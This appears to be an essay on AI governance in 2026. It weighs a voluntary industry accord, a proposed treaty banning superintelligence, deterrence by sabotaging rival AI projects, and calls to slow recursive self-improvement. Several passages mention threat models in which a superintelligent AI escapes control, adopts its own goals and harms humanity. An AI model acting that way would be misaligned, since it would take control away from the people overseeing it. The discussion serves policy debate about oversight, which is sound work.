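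In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. A panel can stop one company from declaring AGI whenever it suits that company, but experts may still disagree about what AGI is. A fixed term has since replaced the AGI trigger, so when Greg Brockman suggested that Astra might be AGI, he presumably didn't put Microsoft's rights in doubt.

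Two companies with expert lawyers and billions of dollars at stake thus came to prefer a fixed date. Regulators can't fully copy this approach, because companies can agree to end a payment on any date, but AI does not become dangerous on a date set in advance. Safety rules therefore still need triggers that people can observe.

### What the Accord and a treaty would cover

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press describes it as an accord for companies to "self-police", and its main provisions are internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These provisions concern how companies govern themselves, although the accord's name suggests rules for AI far beyond human ability. An auditor can check whether a company follows its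 own security rules without deciding whether any of its models is superintelligent.

That is a practical advantage, and it fits the order Trump signed on the same day, which made "superintelligence" the federal government's word for AI in general. But the Accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor could report that a company had ignored its own controls, but the company could continue to ignore them.

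A treaty banning superintelligence would use the word more literally. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, called for one in the magazine Persuasion. A reply there summarises his argument as a fear that current AI is close to a sharp transition to runaway superintelligence, which might escape control, adopt its own goals and wipe out humanity. Its author rejects each part. He regards intelligence as a subjective judgement about many different skills, and he thinks self-improvement would reach a limit, as nearly all processes do. He would prefer government standards and independent experts who test and approve the most powerful systems.

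His objection about intelligence is a real problem for a treaty. Countries would need to agree on when a system was superintelligent before they could accuse anyone of building one, and no current test comes close to settling that. His argument about self-improvement is weaker. He says computers that program themselves are nothing new, because programmers have used software to write other software since the early days of computing. But a program that translates code into machine instructions does not find better ways of building AI. Self-improvement must stop somewhere, but that doesn't show it would stop before AI became dangerous.

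He also objects that the AI that could design a deadly virus could also help develop a vaccine against all such viruses, so a ban might leave humanity without that vaccine. This would be a strong argument against banning AI from biology, but it is weaker against banning superintelligence, because a narrow system might develop the vaccine. If the four properties are separable, a treaty could forbid AI that outperforms people at nearly everything and still permit excellent medical AI. Supporters of a ban therefore also have reason to distinguish the four.

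To be enforceable, such a treaty would probably have to ban something that comes before superintelligence, like closed-loop research or very large training runs. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use without access to a research team, but they would need that access to find out whether people still direct the research.

Hendrycks and colleagues instead expect states to restrain one another by threats, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tries to dominate others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, at first perhaps by secretly degrading its training runs and in the extreme case by attacking its data centres. To keep this arrangement stable, they recommend that states announce in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let others see more of what happens inside the centres.

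Deterrence needs a clear trigger even more than a treaty does, because a mistake could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues call defining escalation thresholds a "wicked" problem, meaning one with no clear criterion of success. A country that attacked at the first rumour of "superintelligence" might destroy a data centre running customer-service chatbots, but if it waited for proof, its rival might already be able to defend itself.

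### The case for acting on one signal

If the properties can follow one another quickly, a government that waits for a separate signal of each may have no time to respond. This is part of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a 12 September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry" and called on AI companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for others.

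The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. The year before, Hendrycks and colleagues argued that voluntary pauses by industry cannot change the race between governments.

When a government should start preparing for superintelligence depends on how long the preparation takes and how soon superintelligence follows once the self-improvement loop closes. Suppose the government needs two years to pass a law and train inspectors. If superintelligence arrives one year after the loop closes, the government has to start at least a year before the loop closes, on weaker evidence. If the gap is ten years, it can wait eight years after the loop closes and learn a great deal in the meantime. A government therefore most needs to know how far apart the properties will arrive, which a single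 forecast date doesn't show.

Amodei's argument doesn't require treating the four properties as one, because a government can use an early sign of one to trigger preparations for another. It could, for example, require preparations for superintelligence once AI had doubled the pace of AI research. Income support can wait for a later signal, because lawmakers can respond to job losses after they begin. In March 2020 the US Congress greatly expanded unemployment benefits within weeks of the first pandemic shutdowns. But if lawmakers waited for a loss of control over AI, their response might have no effect.

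Acting early also means sometimes acting on false alarms, so it matters how much harm a measure does when the alarm is false. If a government installs evaluators and the acceleration then stops, it has wasted money on salaries and annoyed some researchers. If it halts AI development worldwide and the danger turns out to be small, it may have delayed medicines by years. Weak evidence of a self-sustaining loop is therefore enough to justify close monitoring, but justifying a halt takes much stronger evidence or a much higher estimate of the danger.

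### Smith's doubt about the intelligence explosion

Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, thinks people who debate AI safety pay too much attention to the intelligence explosion. He argues that if an explosion starts once AI reaches some level of ability, AI will reach that level sooner or later. Halving the pace of progress might delay the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he does not believe anyone could arrange one. He quotes the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that automation's competitive advantages are so great that a country banning it only ensures someone else gets it first.

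Smith grants that if AI progresses steadily, a slowdown could help alignment research, the attempt to make AI act as people intend. But he thinks that in an intelligence explosion, human researchers would fall behind at once, and the superintelligence would decide what it was aligned to.

This underestimates what could happen in a few extra years. Engineers choose how to train the systems that enter a self-improvement loop, and those systems help shape their successors. Two more years of work on the first systems could therefore matter even if people could do little afterwards. Two years would also be enough time to put evaluators into every leading company.

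Smith also treats AI progress as a single line that leads to the explosion. But in the model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the threshold depends partly on how companies organise their research. If that is right, governments could restrict how much research AI does without people and still allow better products, which would be far less drastic than halting all AI progress. Vinge's point about competition would still apply, because a company or country that broke the rule might gain a large lead.

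Smith's other argument is harder to answer. In three years AI went from failing at simple addition to solving mathematical problems that had defeated everyone, and nobody calls that an intelligence explosion. He expects steady progress like today's to make AI superhuman in most domains within a fairly small number of years, and he sees no obvious reason why an explosion would be more dangerous. An explosion would leave less time to notice and correct mistakes, but a model that can design a pathogen is equally dangerous whether people or other AIs built it. A government that watched only for AIs improving AI without human help would miss such a model if human researchers had trained it. Governments would therefore have to test models for dangerous skills even if they were sure that no explosion was coming.
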